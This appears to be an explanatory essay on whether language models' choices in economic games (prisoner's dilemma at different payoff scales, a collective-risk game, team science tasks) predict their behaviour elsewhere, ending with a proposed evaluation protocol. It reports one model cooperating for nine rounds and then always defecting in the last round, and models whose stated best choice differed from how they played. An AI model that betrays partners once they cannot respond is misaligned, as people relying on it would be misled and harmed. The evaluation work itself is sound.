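Grok was the least cooperative of the five models at λ = 0.01 and the most cooperative at λ = 1, so testing at only one of these values would not have revealed its rank at the other. Its cooperation ranged both lower and higher than any other model's.

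Part of the ranking does not depend on scale. Gemini's lowest cooperation rate at any scale (68.2%) is well above the highest rates of Claude (45.2%) and Qwen (49.4%), so Gemini would rank above both at any combination of scales. Its lowest rate is only 0.2 percentage points above GPT's highest (68.0%), and the margins of error overlap. In English, GPT cooperated more than Gemini at every scale from λ = 0.5 upward.

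The ranking of models at λ = 1 correctly orders all ten pairs at λ = 2, 5 and 10, but only four of the ten at λ = 0.01, which is worse than guessing. Over all nine scales, it is right for 73 of 90 pairs. Predictions to nearby or larger stakes work fairly well, and most of the failures come from penalties of 1 or less. This is less of a problem for an evaluator whose model will only be used with large amounts, though Grok's rate still fell by 22 points between λ = 10 and λ = 100.

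### When the stakes should matter

A model can also be easy to predict because it ignores stakes that should change its choice. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham et al., 2026) tests this with a collective-risk game, designed to study cooperation against climate change. Six players start with 40 units each. The game lasts ten rounds, and in every round a player pays nothing, 2 units or 4 units towards a joint target of 120. If the group meets the target, everyone keeps what they have left. Otherwise, a catastrophe destroys all their savings with probability p.

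If the players split the target equally, each pays 20 units and keeps 20. If nobody contributes, each player keeps 40 with probability 1 − p, or 40(1 − p) on average. At p = 0.1 the average is 36, so the group does better by not contributing. At p = 0.9 the average is 4, so reaching the target is better. The two are equal at p = 0.5. Unlike payoff scaling, changing p gives players a good reason to act differently.

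The researchers had groups of six copies of one model play at eleven risk levels. The table shows players' average total contribution under the original prompt and under a plainer one, in which the researchers told each player that only its own cash payoff mattered.

| | Original, p = 0 | Original, p = 0.1 and 0.9 combined | Own payoff stated, p = 0 | Own payoff stated, p = 0.1 | Own payoff stated, p = 0.9 |
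|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 20.9 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 20.0 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 19.9 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3 235B | 18.0 | 18.4 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 35.1 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |

Under the original prompt, every model except Grok contributed about an equal share at every positive risk level. By contrast, human groups in the original experiment reached the target in half of the games at p = 0.9 and in none at p = 0.1.

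A very cautious player might contribute 20 units even at low risk, because a catastrophe would leave it with nothing. But four of the five models also contributed at p = 0, which caution can't explain, because no catastrophe can happen and a contribution helps nobody. Stating the goal nearly stopped Claude and Gemini from contributing at p = 0, but they still contributed a full share at a risk of 10%. Only GPT-5.6 Luna raised its contribution from a small amount at low risk to an equal share at high risk.

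Misunderstanding doesn't always explain the models' failure to adjust. In separate conversations, Huynh and colleagues asked whether a player would earn more on average by contributing an equal share and reaching the target or by contributing nothing and missing it. Claude, Gemini and GPT mostly answered correctly and changed their answers as the risk changed, but their contributions in the game stayed almost the same. A model's answer about the best choice therefore doesn't reliably show how it will play.

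Four of these models also played the ten-scale prisoner's dilemma, where their cooperation changed even though the incentives stayed the same. In the risk game, contributions hardly changed with the incentives. An evaluator who saw Gemini contribute 20 units at high risk could predict its contribution at low risk almost perfectly, but would be wrong to conclude that it was responding to the risk.

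Group success was harder to predict than individual contributions. All-Gemini groups always reached the target, but when one Qwen player replaced a Gemini player, the group succeeded in only 11 of 30 games. Qwen usually contributed nothing in the last round, and a group whose planned contributions total exactly the target of 120 falls short if one is missing. A model's results with copies of itself can therefore be a poor guide to how its groups do with other partners.

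### The same model in another game

Four models were tested in both games, which allows a rough check of whether cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma predicts contributions in the collective-risk game. Grok contributed most in the collective-risk game, followed by Claude, Gemini and Qwen. Ranking the models by their prisoner's dilemma cooperation rates at λ = 1 gives the same order for five of the six pairs, but ranking them by their rates at λ = 0.01 gives the same order for only one. Whether one game predicts another can therefore depend on the scale of the first game.

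I would not conclude much from this with only four models, especially as Claude, Gemini and Qwen contributed nearly the same amount. The designs also differ, because only the prisoner's dilemma included persona instructions. Treating the largest contributor as the most cooperative is a bigger problem, because Grok's groups kept contributing after they had reached the target, and its players finished with an average expected payoff of 5.0 units when an average of 25.5 was attainable.

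*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, by Affonso (2026), tests 25 models from seven developers on 38 games covering cooperation, coordination, competition, trust, fairness, negotiation, strategic depth and risk. In the prisoner's dilemma, both players earned 3 points if both cooperated and 1 if both defected, while a lone defector earned 5 and the other player nothing. The prompt labelled the two options with randomised letters and showed all earlier rounds. Models played each other and programs with fixed strategies.

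Cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6, while scores for coordination and strategic reasoning varied much less between models. People cooperated about 37% of the time in earlier one-shot experiments. A model's developer explained more of the variation in cooperation and trust than its size, reasoning ability or generation.

Trust scores followed a similar pattern to cooperation, ranging from 0.03 for GPT-5 Nano to 0.66 for Claude Opus 4.5. In bargaining games, however, models that cooperated about 70% of the time did not generally demand a smaller share. Affonso concludes that cooperation and bargaining are separate dimensions, though Anthropic's models demanded 32% to 41% and OpenAI's newest models demanded more. A firm that wants an agent to negotiate prices should therefore test it in negotiation rather than rely on its cooperation rate.

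These rates come from one set of payoffs, so rescaling the payoffs might change them. Still, the 70-point gap between GPT-5 Nano and Claude Opus 4.6 is larger than any single model's range in the ten-scale experiment. Rescaling would need an unusually large effect to reverse their order, but it could more easily reverse the order of models 10 or 20 points apart.

Even within one game, cooperation in the early rounds may not predict cooperation in the last. Gemini 3 Pro began by cooperating 86.9% of the time and stayed above 54% through round 9, then always defected in round 10, when the other player could no longer respond. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 began at 99% to 100% and still cooperated in about 57% of final rounds. People usually cooperate 10% to 20% of the time at that point. An evaluator who stopped after nine rounds would have missed the difference that matters most to a partner about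 to make a final payment.

### The same product name, a newer model

A game result also goes out of date when a developer releases a new version. The table shows cooperation rates from Affonso's study for two series of smaller models.

| OpenAI model | Cooperation | Google model | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini | 50.3% | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 8.3% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 38.5% | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 28.5% |
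| GPT-5 Mini | 6.3% | Gemini 3 Flash | 56.8% |

OpenAI's small models became less cooperative with newer versions while Google's models became more cooperative, so it is hard to predict a new version's behaviour from the previous one's. The fall did not extend to all of OpenAI's later models, as the larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4% of the time.

Defection less than doubled between GPT-4o Mini and GPT-5 Mini, from about 50% to 94%, but the paper warns that a firm switching from the first to the second would get a model that defects 33 times as often. The figure of 33 is the ratio of GPT-4o Mini's *cooperation* rate to GPT-5 Nano's. The increase in defection is still a good reason to repeat a test after an upgrade.

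### Predicting people is a different question

Cera Palatsi, Martin-Gutierrez and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models replicate and predict human cooperation across experiments*, use "predict" to mean that a model's choices match the average choices of people in the same game. They did not ask whether a model's choices in one setting predict its choices in another.

Three small open-weight models, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B, played a set of 121 one-shot games that more than 500 people had played at a games festival in Barcelona. Mutual cooperation always earned 10 points and mutual defection 5. The payoff for defecting against a cooperator ranged from 5 to 15, and for cooperating against a defector from 0 to 10. Some combinations form a prisoner's dilemma, while in others cooperation is the best choice for everyone.

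People cooperated 48% of the time on average, Llama 40%, Qwen 57% and Mistral 72%. Llama's choices across the games came closest to the human pattern, while Qwen's stayed closer to the standard equilibrium. The researchers then used the method to predict results for new games that people had not yet played, which is useful for planning human experiments.

This result is less useful for predicting what a deployed model will do, because the close match with people depended on how Llama was prompted and how its answers were filtered. When Llama just named its choice, its cooperation looked almost random. The human-like pattern appeared after the prompt led Llama through several reasoning steps and another model filtered out answers with faulty logic. A deployed agent may act on the unfiltered answer. Even a perfect match with people in these games would not show that Llama behaves in a negotiation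 as people do, or as it does in the games.

The human data do offer a comparison for prediction across games. The original researchers sorted the players by the rules that their choices seemed to follow:

- 20% were "optimists", who cooperated when mutual cooperation offered the highest payoff;
- 21% were "pessimists", who avoided the worst possible outcome;
- 30% were "envious", and cooperated only when they would not end up behind a defecting partner;
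- 17% were "trustful" and always cooperated;
- 12% followed no clear rule.

A person's choices in some of these games help predict their choices in others if the games have the same form and the person plays them in one sitting. Prediction can fail when the format changes. In the Japanese experiments, people who sent nothing in a single game often cooperated at the lowest stake when they saw several amounts.

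None of these experiments followed the same people from a game to an ordinary decision, such as whether to repay a loan. The television game shows had real jackpots, but the contestants didn't also play a laboratory game, so we can't tell whether one would have predicted their choices. We therefore can't use these human results to judge how well a model's play should predict its conduct in practical work.

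### From games to teamwork

The main positive evidence that cooperation in games predicts conduct elsewhere comes from Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens (2026), in *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows*. They measured how 41 open-weight models played six games, then had teams of the same models write scientific reports. The models came from twelve families and ranged from 0.6 to 70 billion parameters.

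By default, each game had ten players in two groups of five and lasted five rounds, except the collective-risk game, which lasted ten. The researchers ran 50 simulations per model and took one average from each game.

| Game | Decision | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Weakest link | Choose an effort from 0 to 10, and earn twice the lowest effort minus one's own | Effort |
| Common pool | Take up to 10 of 100 shared tokens; the rest triples and everyone shares it | Amount taken |
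| Common pool with sanctions | The same, but a player can then pay 1 token to cost a group member 2 | Amount taken |
| Collective risk | Contribute enough together to avoid a 50% chance of losing all savings | Contribution |
| O-ring | Withdraw shared resources to do one's part of a joint product | Withdrawal |
| Public goods | Keep 10 tokens or put them in a group pool or a global pool | Contribution to the group pool |

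In the practical task, four teams worked in sequence. The first prepared a dataset, the second built a statistical model, the third evaluated it and the last wrote the report. Each team had two or three agents, and all four teams shared one budget of $0.50 to $10, which paid for the text they read and wrote. The projects covered animal populations, faulty sensor readings, medical biomarkers and the mapping of natural resources. The researchers had generated the data, so they knew the correct findings.

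The study included 17,388 simulations under 3,473 combinations of model and conditions. GPT-5.4 mini graded each report from 0 to 1 on accuracy (whether it reported the key findings), quality (whether it included details such as numerical results and statistical tests) and completeness (whether it had all seven sections).

The next table shows how many points higher or lower each score is, on a 100-point scale, for a model whose game measure is one standard deviation higher, if everything else in the regression stays the same.

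| Game measure | Accuracy | Quality | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest link, effort | +1.9 | −3.9 | −9.6 |
| Common pool, amount taken | −6.5 | +65.1 | +4.3 |
| Common pool with sanctions, amount taken | +2.0 | −52.0 | +31.1 |
| Collective risk, contribution | +0.2 | +1.3 | −2.3 |
| O-ring, withdrawal | −2.3 | −16.2 | −23.2 |
| Public goods, contribution to the group pool | −5.2 | +15.1 | −26.8 |

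All of these intervals exclude zero except the one for +4.3. The regression controls for scores on tests of instruction following, general knowledge and mathematics, as well as model size and whether the model was a reasoning variant. It also controls for the task, the budget, how much of the budget the agents could see, the team size and one change to the prompt. The games therefore seem to provide some information about performance that standard tests of ability don't.

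But it is not clear that cooperative models worked better. According to the paper's abstract, models that coordinate and invest in team production write better reports on all three measures, but in the regression only O-ring withdrawal has the same sign on all three. Models that put more effort into the weakest-link game wrote more accurate reports, but of lower quality and with more missing sections. For each of the five other games, the less cooperative models wrote more complete reports, and the difference is clear for four of them.

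The O-ring result is hard to interpret. Suppose all ten players withdraw the same amount. At 5 units each, the group's output is about 23, below the required 50, so the project fails and everyone loses their 5 units. At 6, output is about 54, and each player earns 14, the reward of 20 minus the cost of 6. At 10, the project also succeeds, but each player earns only 10. Withdrawing more is therefore helpful up to 6 units and wasteful after that. The negative coefficients can be read as showing that wasteful models did worse only if most models were already withdrawing at least 6. Kumar and colleagues conclude that models which "withdraw from joint processes" perform worse, but in this game a player abandons the team by withdrawing nothing.

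The two largest numbers in the table, +65 and −52, also need to be read with caution. The common-pool games with and without sanctions are nearly the same, so a model that takes a lot in one probably takes a lot in the other. If both measures rise by one standard deviation, their effects on quality mostly cancel, leaving +13. Regressions often produce large opposite effects like these when two predictors overlap.

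The 3,473 combinations also provide fewer than 3,473 independent observations, because each model has only one set of game results. The predictors therefore vary across only 41 models, while the regression uses eleven facts about each model. The published equation has no separate term for whatever else makes a model good or bad at the task, so the intervals are probably too narrow. The coefficients describe the models in the sample, and forecasts for a model outside it could be much less accurate.

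Telling models to consider what the other players were thinking tests causation more directly. In the games, this instruction made models play closer to the best outcome for the group. In the science task, it raised completeness by about 2 points but had no clear effect on accuracy or quality. If greater cooperation in the games had produced better reports, the improvement would probably have been broader. Kumar and colleagues describe their main results as predictive associations and don't claim that cooperation caused the differences.

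The task may also call for thrift more than cooperation. All the agents were working on one project and had no private earnings, so an agent that overspent hurt its own goal as well as everyone else's. Two firms' agents dividing a contract would have competing goals, as players in a prisoner's dilemma do. The study also did not multiply the game payoffs by a common factor, so it can't show whether the same profile would appear at other stakes.

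Still, the games are quick enough to be useful as a first screen. Running all six took a median of 1.5 minutes, compared with 10.4 for one run of the science task. The researchers estimate that repeating the games about 20 times gives a reliable profile. That takes about as long as three runs of the science task.

### A test to run before relying on a game

An evaluator can measure how well game results predict a particular model's choices by holding back some conditions and forecasting what the model will do in them. A small version could use a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, as follows.

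1. Write the game in one neutral version and three stories close to the intended use. In separate conversations, ask the model what each pair of choices would earn, and rewrite any story that it misreads. Leave out persona instructions unless the deployed model will have them.
2. Multiply the payoffs by 0.1, 1, 10 and 100. Put one amount in each fresh conversation, and randomise the order of the requests and of the two options.
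3. Add a version that ranks the four outcomes without giving numbers.
4. Add a version in which cooperating earns more whatever the partner does. A model whose cooperation rate doesn't rise may be predictable only because it ignores the payoffs.
5. Write down a forecast for payoffs multiplied by 10,000, in the four existing versions and in one new story. Then run those conditions.

The prediction error is the average absolute difference between the forecast and observed cooperation rates. The evaluator should report it separately for the existing versions and the new story, because a model may cope with larger numbers but not with an unfamiliar setting. She should also compare it with the error from a simple guess, such as the average rate of several other models. If the guess is just as accurate, the test has not improved the forecast, as happened with GPT-5.4 Nano.

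Some error will come from chance. With 100 answers per condition and a true cooperation rate of 50%, two measurements of an unchanging model would differ by 5 to 6 percentage points on average. An error of that size is not evidence that the model responds to stakes.

Han and colleagues' results show what to expect from testing several scales. Suppose we hold out λ = 1,000 and forecast its rate in two ways, first from the rate at λ = 1 alone and then from the average of the nine smaller scales.

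| | Forecast from λ = 1 | Forecast from nine scales | Observed at λ = 1,000 | Range at the nine scales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 45.2% | 41.6% | 40.1% | 37.1–45.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 57.6% | 60.1% | 65.3% | 43.8–68.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 77.4% | 75.9% | 68.2% | 69.4–87.2% |
| Qwen3 235B | 41.6% | 43.8% | 41.1% | 39.9–49.4% |
| Grok 4.20 | 80.9% | 69.6% | 86.5% | 27.4–91.0% |

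The average of nine scales forecasts no better than the single scale. Its mean error is 6.8 points, compared with 5.6, mainly because Grok's low rates at the smallest payoffs pull that model's average down. But the extra scales show how much to trust the forecast. Four of the five observed rates fall within the earlier range, and Gemini's falls about a point outside it. Grok's range is so wide that an evaluator would know not to rely on any single figure, which she could not have learned from the result at λ = 1.

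The whole test needs about 2,900 answers and would cost less than $5 at the prices in the ten-scale experiment, where 40,000 decisions cost between $3.68 and $67 per model. A model that reasons at length before answering would cost more. If the agent will deal with the same partner repeatedly, the test should include repeated games with a range of partners and measure cooperation in the last round separately. If the agent will do work other than playing games, the held-out conditions should include a sample of that work, with amounts as large as the agent will handle.
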